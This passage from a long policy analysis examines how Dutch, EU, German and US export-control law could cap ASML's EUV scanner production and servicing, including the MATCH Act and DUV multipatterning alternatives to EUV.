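Total withdrawal would give fabs the strongest incentive to become independent of ASML, and ASML would lose track of how its machines are running. Fouquet argues, as 王 reports, that ASML knows the condition of its machines because it services them. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, adds that the scanners produce data that even the fabs cannot see, and that ASML uses it to develop its next machines. If ASML left China, a local toolmaker could take over the fleet and the data,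 and could study the machines part by part. The engineer opposes the bill and is writing about DUV machines in China, but a worldwide withdrawal would give the same opportunity to TSMC and Samsung, which have more money and far more EUV scanners to learn from.

A software update might limit what a machine can do without disabling it. ChinaTalk's *Lithography* suggests that ASML could comply with limits on DUV machines in China by remotely reducing their alignment accuracy to 2.5 nanometres, and could presumably restore it if the rules changed. An update could do this because many past improvements in alignment came from software. An EUV scanner with an error that large would be of little use for the finest layers, so a government could in principle restrict the most advanced processes without affecting older ones. As with remote disabling, this would work only if the owner kept the machine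 connected or had to accept the update to get parts.

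## Dutch export licences: what they cover and what a worldwide limit would need

The Dutch government already has the legal power to stop ASML from sending EUV scanners and their specialised parts to Taiwan and South Korea. It has much less power over sales to the United States, Japan and other EU countries, and almost none over repairs by engineers who live abroad. The rules let officials judge individual exports to particular users, but a worldwide limit would have to control the total.

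### The EU list and the Dutch licence

Article 3 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) requires a licence to export any item listed in Annex I, which covers "dual-use" goods (those with both civil and military uses). Scanners come under entry 3B001.f. As worded in the European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1* (2022), that entry covers every scanner whose light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which includes all EUV machines.

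The same entry covers "specially designed components and accessories", and another covers software specially designed for using the equipment. A collector or a droplet generator therefore needs a licence, as a whole scanner does, but an ordinary pump or cable does not. Exporting also includes sending software or technical information out of the EU electronically, or describing controlled technology over the phone.

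ASML, as the exporter, applies for the licence in the Netherlands, where it is established. Dutch Customs handles the application, and the minister responsible for foreign trade makes the final decision. Exporters of chipmaking equipment can also file a trial application, according to the form from the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration.

An individual licence covers one customer, while a global licence covers a type of item and can include several customers or countries. Both normally last up to two years. Global licences can carry quantity limits. The EU's standard form has columns for the amount used and the amount left, so the paperwork for a yearly quota of scanners already exists.

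Article 15 requires governments to weigh "all relevant considerations", including international obligations, sanctions, national foreign and security policy, the intended use, and the risk that the goods end up elsewhere. They can refuse a licence under Article 16, or suspend or revoke one already granted. They must then inform the other member states and the Commission, and review a refusal within three years. Another member state that receives an essentially identical application must consult the country that refused, but can still grant the licence.

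Neither the regulation nor the Dutch order on chipmaking equipment sets out an appeal procedure for exporters. ASML would have to use the ordinary Dutch procedure for challenging administrative decisions, first objecting to the minister, normally within six weeks, and then appealing to a court. An objection does not normally suspend the decision, so shipments would stay blocked in the meantime.

### Dutch decisions from 2019 to 2025

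The Netherlands first used these powers against EUV in 2019, when it stopped ASML from exporting the machines to China. It needed no new law, since EUV was already on the EU list. Casteels writes that the government withdrew the licence after Mark Rutte, then prime minister, visited the White House, while others say it chose not to renew a licence that had run out. Because licences are short-term, a government can end exports by letting a licence expire.

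The EU list also covers scanners that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, as calculated with the Rayleigh formula and a k₁ of 0.35. ASML's best DUV immersion scanners were not on the list because, with that k₁, their smallest feature comes to 193 × 0.35 / 1.35, or 50 nanometres.

In June 2023 the Dutch government published its own order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), in the official gazette, the Staatscourant. The order set k₁ at 0.25, which lowers the calculated resolution to 36 nanometres. To spare older models, it covers only machines that can also align one layer with another to within 1.5 nanometres. Silicon Semiconductor's *Dutch Government publishes additional semiconductor export measures* reports that ASML took this to mean it needed a licence for every shipment of its NXT:2000i and later DUV immersion models.

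The order rests on Article 9 of the EU regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. The order also covers EUV pellicles, the thin films that protect masks. This gives the Netherlands some control over a part that other companies supply, but only if they export it from Dutch territory.

Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp van 2 september* (2024) extended the rule to machines with an alignment error of up to 2.4 nanometres, effective the day after publication. The change brought in the NXT:1970i and 1980i, for which ASML had previously applied to the US government for export licences. ASML called it a technical change and expected no financial effect, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands expands chip equipment controls ASML expects no impact* (2024). ChinaTalk's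 idea of degrading DUV machines to 2.5 nanometres would put them just outside the 2.4-nanometre limit.

The next extension covered upgrades. Since April 2025, under Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp van 13 januari* (2025), exporters have needed a licence for equipment that raises the hourly output of these DUV scanners by 1% or more, a threshold low enough to cover almost any improvement worth selling. The rule does not apply to EUV, but it shows that a government can define an upgrade in law, which any limit on EUV capacity would have to do.

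In November 2025 the EU took over many of the Dutch controls. The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) replaced the old list and added EUV pellicles and the more advanced DUV scanners. The Dutch government then removed those items from its own order, but kept older DUV scanners and the 1% rule under Dutch law (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025*, 2025). According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, the new list includes items that EU member states supported but the international export-control groups could not agree on unanimously. The EU can therefore extend its controls without waiting for those groups.

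### The United States, Japan and Ireland

The EU has issued a general licence, EU001, for exports to close partners, including Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. It covers everything in Annex I except a short list of very sensitive items, which does not include scanners. ASML has to declare that it is using the licence and notify the Dutch authorities the first time, but it does not need their approval for each scanner it ships to Intel's fabs in Arizona.

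Taiwan and South Korea are not on that list, and no other EU general licence covers exports of new scanners to either. ASML therefore needs an individual or global licence to ship them there, unless the Dutch government has issued its own general licence, which seems unlikely.

By refusing licences for exports to Taiwan and South Korea, the Netherlands could restrict supply to the companies that own roughly four fifths of the world's EUV scanners. But ASML could still sell the same machines to fabs in the United States and Japan, including ones that TSMC and Samsung own. World output would grow more slowly until chipmakers had built new fabs there. After that, the main effect would be to move chipmaking out of Taiwan and South Korea.

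The Netherlands could not easily close this gap alone. It can bar an exporter from using EU001 only if it reasonably suspects that the exporter will not comply with the rules. The European Commission can remove scanners from this general licence. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have two months to object, and either can extend that by another two. There is a faster procedure for removing a whole country, but using it against the United States would be far too broad, because it would also end the general licence for every other listed product sold there.

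Sales within the EU are even less restricted. A transfer from one member state to another needs a licence only if the item appears in Annex IV, a much shorter list that includes stealth materials and missile parts, or if it is bound for a destination outside the EU. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2023) notes that the Dutch order also exempts such transfers. ASML can therefore keep supplying Intel's fab in Ireland. If every other region faced a limit, chipmakers could expand freely only in the EU and would presumably start building there.

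Adding EUV scanners to Annex IV would make transfers within the EU require a licence, and because EU001 excludes everything in Annex IV, exports to the United States and Japan would need one too. This looks like the neatest change available, but the Commission might struggle to defend it. Annex IV has to take account of the treaty rule that lets member states restrict trade with each other for reasons such as public security, and commercial scanners would look out of place beside the items now on it. The change would also not affect scanners already in Ireland. Limiting their output would require a new EU law on the use of the machines.

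### Parts, software and engineers

For service work, the need for a licence depends on what crosses the border and where it goes.

| What ASML supplies | Taiwan | South Korea | United States, Japan | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner | licence | licence | general licence | none needed |
| New specialised part | licence | licence, unless it replaces a returned part | general licence | none needed |
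| Part repaired in the EU and sent back | licence | general licence, for five years | general licence | none needed |
| Software update for the scanner | licence | licence | general licence | none needed |
| Engineer's visit or advice | normally none | normally none | none needed | none needed |
| Part from a depot already in the country | none under EU law | none under EU law | none under EU law | none needed |

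Another general licence, EU003, makes repairs easier for South Korea but does not cover Taiwan. It lets an exporter return a repaired part, or replace it with one of the same quality, within five years of the original export licence. The part must go to the original user and must not improve what the equipment can do. ASML reuses about 90% of returned parts, so EU003 could cover much of the parts supply to Samsung and SK Hynix. EU003 stops applying if the government suspends or revokes the original licence, so the Netherlands could end the exemption without EU action.

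The regulation defines technical assistance broadly, including repair, maintenance, training and advice, whether in person, online or by phone. Hughes Hubbard's *The new EU dual use regulation enters into force* points out that the definition could in theory include services that pass on no technology. But an engineer needs a licence only if the authorities say, or the engineer's employer knows, that the equipment is meant for weapons of mass destruction, military uses in a country under an arms embargo, or parts for illegally exported military goods. Repairing a scanner that prints commercial AI chips for TSMC does not meet this condition.

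Widening the list of uses would not by itself stop repairs, because the regulation exempts assistance to the countries covered by EU001 and the minimum assistance needed to install, operate, check or repair an item that the government licensed for export. TSMC's scanners left the Netherlands under such licences. To halt servicing, the EU would have to amend the regulation to remove both exemptions and require a licence to repair any EUV scanner, whatever its use.

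It is less certain whether repair instructions need a licence. The Dutch order of 2023 covered technology needed to use scanners with light shorter than 193 nanometres, but the 2024 version dropped those scanners because the EU list already covered them. The EU's entry for such technology has traditionally covered developing and producing equipment, not using it. A repair manual for an EUV scanner may therefore need no licence, even though the accompanying software update does. A government planning to cut off service would want to settle whether the manual needs a licence first.

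Engineers who live abroad are harder to control. The rules on technical assistance apply to help given from the EU, to people and companies based in the EU who work elsewhere, and to help given to foreign visitors to the EU. They cover an engineer from Veldhoven on a trip to Taiwan and a specialist advising by video from Veldhoven, but generally not a Taiwanese engineer employed by ASML's local subsidiary. This is a large gap, because ASML's local teams solve about 95% of problems.

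Since 2024 the EU has required European companies to make their best efforts to stop foreign subsidiaries from undermining its sanctions on Russia. A similar duty could cover ASML's subsidiaries, but it would not stop TSMC from hiring the subsidiaries' engineers. Taiwan would have to pass its own law to prevent that.

EU export law also mostly doesn't cover parts in foreign depots, because it stops applying once goods have left the EU, whereas American law continues to apply to some goods after export. An EU rule does cover brokers who arrange sales between two countries outside the EU, but it has the same weapons and military triggers as the rule on technical assistance. The Dutch government could instead attach conditions to licences for future parts, such as requiring ASML to report its foreign stocks or to release a part only in exchange for a worn one. But the 2023 order describes conditions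 mainly as a way to ensure that goods arrive and that the buyer uses them as declared, so ASML could argue that rationing goes beyond that.

### Security grounds and a general cap

A minister who wanted to refuse every EUV licence would have some legal support. Article 15 is open-ended and names national foreign and security policy. The 2023 order justifies licensing mainly by the risk that advanced chips will go into weapons, but it also mentions other significant long-term effects on the security of the Netherlands and its allies. A government that concluded the total amount of AI computing was itself dangerous could try to rely on that wording. The EU's Court of Justice has also read public security broadly, accepting in *Werner* and *Leifer* (1995) that it includes a country's external security.

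The Dutch government's explanations weigh against using its export controls to impose a worldwide cap. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) quotes the minister as wanting to avoid unnecessary disruption to chipmaking worldwide, and a cap would cause disruption. A year later, the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) said that officials assess each application separately and that the measure is "not an export ban". The government does call its policy country-neutral, so refusing TSMC would not break a promise to target only certain countries. But officials normally ask who will use a machine and for what. Under a cap, they would refuse a trustworthy customer with a lawful purpose because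 other customers had already bought too many.

A court would probably want evidence of the danger and an explanation of why a milder measure would not work. The government might well win if it suspended licences for a few months in an emergency, but a permanent cap would be hard to defend under the present rules.

A treaty would greatly strengthen the legal basis for a worldwide limit. Article 15 lists international obligations as its first consideration, and the Commission can amend Annex I to match treaties that member states have ratified. But the Netherlands probably could not conclude a treaty on export quotas by itself, because the EU is responsible for trade policy. Taiwan would need a separate arrangement, since most governments do not recognise it as a state.

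World trade law raises a similar difficulty. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade forbids most limits on the quantity of exports. Its security exception, Article XXI, lets a government do what it considers necessary for its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances. These include trade that supplies a military establishment, and war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel ruled, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that panels can check whether such an emergency exists. A permanent cap on chips for data centres would be hard to describe in those terms.

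Article XXI also protects measures a government takes to meet its UN Charter obligations to maintain peace and security, so a binding Security Council resolution would give the best protection. An agreement among the chipmaking countries would help almost as much in practice, because the governments with the most reason to complain would already have accepted the cap.

### What the Dutch government wants

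In 2026 the Dutch government has been trying to prevent further restrictions. On 26 November Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" over the MATCH Act, the American bill that would end ASML's servicing in China. He said the bill went much too far, and that the cabinet was working with Brussels because the bill would affect the whole EU (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). The government maintains that it should set the export rules for Dutch companies itself.

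The Netherlands does cooperate with Washington in other ways. On 23 June Sjoerdsma signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance whose members coordinate their chip and AI supply chains to depend less on China. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, reports that the Netherlands attended the launch the previous December but waited to join until the same day as the European Commission. Sjoerdsma was in Washington mainly to lobby against the bill. The alliance already included Japan and South Korea, so its members could use it to discuss a limit on EUV. But they joined to make their supply of chips more secure, and a cap would reduce that supply.

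Casteels argues that the Netherlands could not use its control over ASML independently. Less than 1% of ASML's revenue in 2025 came from Europe, and the company depends on American, German, Japanese and Taiwanese suppliers. Every major Dutch restriction so far has followed American pressure. The United States can also extend its export rules to foreign products that contain American technology, and the Netherlands has no comparable power. Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk, of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, are more optimistic, arguing that Washington's need for Dutch cooperation gives Europe influence. Casteels replies that this influence belongs to the Netherlands, not Europe, because each EU member state makes its own export decisions, and that the Netherlands needs America much more than the reverse.

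That reply is only partly right about the law. The Netherlands decides on individual licences, but the Commission controls the general licence for the United States and Japan, so a cap would need action by both the Netherlands and the Commission. Casteels is more convincing on politics. A minister could suspend the licences for Taiwan and South Korea in a day, but keeping them suspended for years would mean resisting those two governments, the United States and ASML. No Dutch government has said it wants such a policy.

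The Dutch government sometimes goes against American wishes. In May 2026 it blocked an American company from buying Solvinity, which runs the country's digital identity system. But that decision affected one Dutch firm, while a cap on EUV would affect the main suppliers of nearly every large American technology company. Casteels's objections apply mostly to a cap that the Netherlands imposed alone. If Washington supported the cap, the main obstacles would be the exemptions in EU law.

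## How the United States and Germany could also halt supply

ASML assembles its scanners in the Netherlands, but it cannot finish one without modules from California, Connecticut and southern Germany. The American and German governments could therefore each stop production of new machines, and eventually many repairs, whatever the Dutch government decided. The United States has much stronger legal tools than Germany. A bill before Congress in December 2026 would require the American government to use some of those tools against ASML's business in China.

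### Four modules with one maker each

Every EUV scanner needs parts made at two sites in the United States and two in Germany. ASML's plant in San Diego, formerly Cymer, makes the light source and its droplet generators, and its plant in Wilton, Connecticut, makes the stage that carries the mask. In Germany, Zeiss makes the mirrors and collectors in Oberkochen, and TRUMPF makes the drive lasers in Ditzingen, near Stuttgart.

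If a government blocked shipments of one of these modules, ASML could keep finishing scanners until its stock in Veldhoven ran out. At the 85 machines a year planned for 2027, it would use a set of modules about every four days, so ten spare light sources would last about six weeks. ASML is unlikely to keep a large reserve of such expensive modules while customers are waiting for every machine it can build, so production of new scanners would probably stop within a few months.

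The effect on scanners already in fabs would vary much more. The table's estimates rest on the part lifetimes given earlier.

| Module | Government that could block it | New scanners | Existing scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source and droplet generators | United States | stop within months | could stop about six weeks after the last spare generator, unless fabs can refurbish them |
| Mask stage | United States | stop within months | little effect until a stage fails |
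| Mirrors and collectors | Germany | stop within months, with a slow recovery afterwards | gradual loss of light as collectors get dirty |
| Drive laser | Germany | stop within months | one machine at a time, as lasers fail |

An American export ban would not affect the EUV scanners in Arizona and Oregon, because droplet generators sent there from San Diego stay in the country. A German ban on exporting collectors would affect scanners everywhere, including those in the two states. Germany also has ASML's Berlin plant, which makes the wafer clamps. A fire there in 2022 hardly affected output, so a short interruption at a sole supplier does not necessarily halt production.

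Japan could halt EUV chip production without restricting ASML, because Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers for EUV and develop them afterwards.

### What Berlin could do

Germany has less power to halt Zeiss's mirror shipments than it may seem, because the mirrors go to another EU country. The EU's licence rule for transfers between member states of items ultimately bound for outside the EU does not cover items that will first be processed or worked on in another member state. The rule therefore almost certainly does not cover mirrors that ASML builds into a scanner in Veldhoven. It probably does cover a spare collector that only passes through an ASML warehouse on its way to Taiwan, so Germany could block some repairs more easily than new machines.

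Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act also allows the economics ministry to prohibit a particular transaction to avert a danger to the country's essential security interests or foreign relations, if the foreign and finance ministries agree. The order lapses after six months unless the government replaces it with a regulation. A six-month halt in mirror deliveries would prevent ASML from making about 42 scanners at the 2027 pace, minus any it could build from stock.

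ASML or the Dutch government could challenge such an order under the EU's rules on trade between member states. The order would also harm two of Germany's leading manufacturers. Germany seems more likely to support a limit others had agreed on than to start one.

TRUMPF's stock near ASML gives the Netherlands a small cushion. A German order would not reach parts already on Dutch territory.

### American export law

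The US Commerce Department runs most American export controls. It normally lets parts for chipmaking machines go to the Netherlands without a licence, but it could require one by publishing a rule. It can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. In August 2022 it sent Nvidia such a letter, requiring a licence, effective immediately, to sell its best AI chips to China. A letter to ASML's American subsidiary could stop shipments of light sources from San Diego just as quickly.

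The department can also attach conditions to a licence, which makes the control much more precise than a ban. It could let a light source go to Veldhoven on condition that ASML not deliver the finished scanner to a named country or company. Since each scanner needs one source, licensing 65 sources a year would limit ASML to about 65 new scanners. But ASML also ships source parts as spares, so officials would have to make sure it was not building extra sources from them.

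American law also applies to some goods made abroad. The Foreign Direct Product Rule covers foreign items made directly with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment was made with such technology or software. The rule applies only to the destinations, users or uses that the Commerce Department specifies. In 2020 the department used it to cut Huawei off from chips made in Taiwan, and TSMC complied.

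Under a separate rule, a foreign product normally becomes subject to US controls if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, but the Commerce Department can lower the threshold to zero. It did this in 2023 for some DUV scanners bound for advanced Chinese fabs, so for a while ASML had to apply to Washington to export the NXT:1970i and 1980i. An EUV scanner would exceed a threshold of zero because its light source comes from San Diego.

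The controls on people are weaker than those on goods. Since October 2022, "US persons" have needed a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. The rule, which led to the withdrawal from YMTC, took effect five days after its release. A year later the department exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in allied countries, including the Netherlands.

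Applying the 2022 rule on US persons to fabs in Taiwan would be difficult. The export control statute allows limits on US persons only for particular activities, such as work on weapons of mass destruction or for foreign military and intelligence services. Commerce justified the rule by linking advanced chips to such weapons, and that argument would be hard to make about TSMC. Most of ASML's engineers in Taiwan and South Korea are presumably not Americans, so the rule would matter mainly for the light-source specialists in San Diego, who count as US persons even when they only advise by video.

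### The MATCH Act as introduced

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* would combine several of these tools and set a deadline for using them. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the original text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors from both parties.

The bill covers chipmaking machines and components that China and other "countries of concern" do not mass-produce at a level comparable to the market leader's. It lists all DUV immersion scanners, regardless of how accurately they align layers, and certain etching and metal-deposition tools. It also covers everything that already needs an export licence for those countries, including EUV machines. Since China has no EUV scanners from ASML, the practical effect would be on DUV.

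The bill's strictest rules apply to certain facilities, including any advanced-chip plant in a country of concern and any plant belonging to Huawei, Hua Hong, SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or a Chinese manufacturer of chipmaking equipment. The rules also cover any plant that such a company has ever owned, as well as its affiliates and research partners. The bill exempts existing foreign-owned fabs in China, so Samsung and SK Hynix could keep supplying theirs.

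For those facilities, the bill would end servicing as well as sales. It defines servicing as in-person or remote work, including installation, calibration, repair, training, software updates and troubleshooting. That would cover a Zeiss specialist guiding a repair by video. The bill also avoids the gap in EU law for engineers who live abroad, because its licence requirement depends on where the machine is, not on who repairs it.

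The timetable starts when the bill becomes law:

| Days after enactment | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | American officials begin asking allies to adopt matching controls |
| 60 | They give Congress a list of the equipment and facilities covered |
| 90 | They brief Congress on the talks |
| 150 | They certify that all allied suppliers have matched the controls, or name those that have not |
| up to 240 | The latest deadline, if they use a single waiver |

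If an ally had not acted by the deadline, the United States would have to impose the controls itself on goods exported from that country. Officials could claim jurisdiction over the machines directly, or restrict what their makers could do with essential American components. They would also have to refuse licences for servicing. Once the ally adopted equivalent rules, the United States could lift its own, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its controls. The act would expire after five years.

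Under the bill, American law could reach any foreign product that contains any controlled American content, or that contains chips presumed to have been made or designed with American technology. Almost every modern chip fits that description, so nearly any spare part with electronics in it would be covered. A bare mirror from Zeiss contains no chips, so Washington would need some other connection, such as American equipment in the plant that made it.

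A worldwide limit could copy the bill's deadline and its threat to act alone. At its 2027 pace, ASML would deliver about 35 EUV scanners in the 150 days the bill allows before controls begin. That is tolerable, but a worldwide limit would also need to restrict orders for spare parts from the first day to prevent hoarding.

### How two revisions softened it

Three weeks later, Baumgartner offered a substitute for the bill's entire text in committee (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). In June he proposed a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

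| | Introduced, April | Committee substitute, April | Defence bill amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Licences for sales | policy of denial | presumption of denial | presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed facilities | licence, policy of denial | licence, no stated policy of denial | licence, no stated policy of denial |
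| Allies' part in choosing targets | none stated | none stated | officials consult them |

Officials refuse every application under a policy of denial, whereas a presumption of denial lets them approve one if the applicant gives a good enough reason. The difference can be large in practice. Huawei's suppliers obtained licences worth billions of dollars after 2019, under rules that mostly set a presumption of denial.

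The change to servicing matters more here. The original would have required ASML to stop working on machines at the listed facilities. Under either revision, ASML could apply for a licence, which officials could grant or refuse. Both revisions would also require officials to certify that they and their allies review servicing applications "under the same standard". This could mean the presumption of denial for sales mentioned in the preceding clause, or only that America and its allies should treat applications alike. A government that wanted to stop servicing completely would need the original wording, but one that wanted to ration it would prefer the revised wording, because it could then approve some repairs and refuse others.

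The revisions also mention an existing rule, General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone, including foreigners, to service an item if they know that its export broke American law. The rule is a strong tool against smuggled machines, but it would be no use against TSMC or Samsung, whose scanners were exported legally.

Both revisions protect American toolmakers from bearing the cost alone by specifying that the act does not direct officials to adopt unilateral controls where an ally's controls lack the same practical effect. This provision is in tension with the requirement to act when an ally refuses. Officials reluctant to confront the Dutch government could cite it to justify delay.

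### Progress in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it. The House passed its defence bill by 216 to 212 on 22 July, but a week earlier the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *FY2027 NDAA*). By then there was a move to add three export control measures on China to the defence bill, and Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

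American Compass and two allied groups have since urged House leaders to accept the Senate's package of amendments, which they say contains a stronger MATCH Act. If they are right, the softened wording may not be final.

Reports from early December conflict. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites a Politico report of 3 December that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had backed adding a group of chip bills to the defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says his approval was the last one needed to attach three export control bills. *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026) reported on 7 December that a vote was due later that month. But the next day, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego,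 a Democratic senator, considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought it might not make it into the defence bill.

As of 8 December 2026, the act was not law. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so "postponed until 2027" would mean reintroducing it. If it passed in late December with the 240-day deadline, the United States would have to act against any ally that had not complied by about the end of August 2027, or by late October with the extension.

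The Dutch government told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). It could ask the EU to forbid European companies to comply with the bill, using the blocking statute that the EU has used against American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. This could put ASML under contradictory American and European orders, but it could not force the United States to allow the export of light sources from California.

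### Using the same powers on allies and at home

The MATCH Act could not itself impose a worldwide limit. Its countries of concern are China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, plus any others the secretary of state designates from among countries under an American arms embargo. Taiwan and South Korea are not among them.

But the Commerce Department would not need the act. The export control statute already lets it restrict goods to protect national security, further American foreign policy, or fulfil declared international obligations, and a treaty limiting EUV would fit the last of these well. The statute also exempts the department's rules from the usual public consultation and most court review, so a company in Taiwan or South Korea would have little chance of stopping an American limit in court. A Dutch minister would have to defend a refusal before a judge.

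The United States could block new scanners and American-made parts for TSMC's fabs in Taiwan within days, if it were willing to accept the consequences. Nvidia, Apple and most other large American chip designers depend on those fabs, and their dependence protects TSMC more than anything in the law does.

Export controls give the United States less power over fabs at home than abroad. They do not cover a part shipped from San Diego to Arizona, or limit how hard Intel runs its machines. They could still stop most new scanners from reaching American fabs, because the light source and mask stage must leave the country for assembly in Veldhoven. To control the rest, the president would have to use laws written for other purposes. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act allows limits on imports that threaten national security, which could include scanners and German collectors. The Defense Production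 Act allows the president to allocate materials and services for national defence, and might support rationing of parts. A direct limit on a fab's output would probably need a new law.

Other countries would have good reason to suspect that a limit enforced only through American export controls would favour American fabs. The American government has spent billions of dollars to bring advanced chipmaking to the United States, and in August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in Intel.

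European controls could address that suspicion. Fabs in the United States need collectors from Zeiss and scanners from ASML, so a joint Dutch and German restriction would bind them too, once the EU had changed its general licence for exports to the United States. A limit on all fabs would need both American controls, which can restrict fabs in Asia, and European controls, which can restrict fabs in the United States.

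### Stopping is easier than guaranteeing

Suppose the Netherlands, Germany and the United States each decide how many scanners' worth of parts to release in a year. ASML can build no more scanners than the lowest of the three limits. If two governments approve parts for 65 scanners and the third approves parts for 20, ASML can build at most 20.

This shared control helps a limit in one respect, because a government that wanted to break an agreed quota by letting ASML build more machines would need the other two to cooperate. Without them, even the Dutch government could only allow ASML to build what it could from parts already in the Netherlands.

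Because the Netherlands, the United States and Germany could each halt supply, nobody can promise chipmakers their share. If each government had a 95% chance of keeping its parts flowing in any given year, and the risks were independent, all three would do so for five years running only 46% of the time. The 95% is invented, and the risks would not be independent, since these governments often act together and might retaliate against each other. Still, a quota that needs several governments to keep cooperating is much less dependable than a quota that needs only one.

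A chipmaker such as TSMC might accept a quota of 30 scanners a year if it trusted that all 30 would arrive. If it thought the US government might later hold some back to help Intel, it would have more reason to oppose the quota and to stockpile parts.

A reserve of parts could make the promise more believable. To cover six months of a 65-machine quota, ASML would need to keep about 33 sets of American and German modules in the Netherlands. Fabs would want reserves too, especially of droplet generators. But each month of spares would let a fab ignore a cut-off for another month, so governments would have to choose between giving chipmakers a secure supply and keeping the power to stop them quickly.

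## Making advanced chips without new ASML machines

Chipmakers that could not get enough EUV scanners would look for other ways to make AI chips. Most methods that could produce large volumes before 2030 use DUV immersion lithography, which ASML dominates almost as much as EUV. Rival machines that could match EUV are probably a decade or more from mass production.

### Several DUV exposures for one EUV exposure

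A DUV immersion scanner can print features down to 38 nanometres, so its tightest pattern of parallel lines repeats about every 76 nanometres. This distance is the pitch, and a fab can halve it by double patterning. The fab prints lines at a pitch within the scanner's limit, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film off the flat surfaces so that it stays only on the sides of the lines. It then removes the lines. Each one leaves behind two thin walls of film, which act as the mask for a pattern twice as dense. Quadruple patterning repeats the process to reach a quarter of the original pitch. The fab then needs more exposures to cut the lines to length.

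SMIC uses both methods in N+3, its most advanced process. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) describe taking apart a Huawei phone processor made with this process. STEEL is the teardown laboratory of Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis. They infer that SMIC prints one set of transistor features at a pitch of 128 nanometres and halves the pitch twice, to 32 nanometres. The finest wiring, at a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, also needs quadruple patterning, and the next two layers need double patterning.

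The result is 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's 6-nanometre process, which uses EUV. According to TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, it is still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes. The chip also uses a lot of power. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does more than five times as much work per watt. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's design, not SMIC's process.

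The extra steps take time and lower yield. *The Fab visualizations*, an online book about chipmaking, cites industry estimates that making a 7-nanometre chip takes about nine exposures with EUV and 30 to 34 with DUV, presumably for all the finest layers together. If misalignment at each of about 23 extra exposures spoiled 1% of the chips (an invented figure), the fab would lose about a fifth of them. A TechInsights analyst quoted by 3DTested expects N+3 to have significant yield problems.

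SMIC may be able to go further. STEEL Team and colleagues estimate that a successor could match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process without EUV. The one after that could match a version of Intel's 18A if SMIC moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer. Each step would be harder and more expensive than the one before. The estimates cover density, not yield.

Other chipmakers could probably do better without EUV than SMIC has, because export controls also deny SMIC many of the best machines for other steps. TSMC began volume production at 7 nanometres in 2018 with DUV immersion alone, and Intel made its comparable process without EUV. Under a worldwide limit on EUV, both could still buy the best equipment for everything else.

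### How many immersion scanners it would take

ASML had 98.7% of the immersion scanner market in 2024 and Nikon had the rest, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*. It has capacity for about 130 in 2026, plans 30% more for 2027, and is looking into another 30% for 2028. With both increases, it could make about 390 machines over 2027 and 2028.

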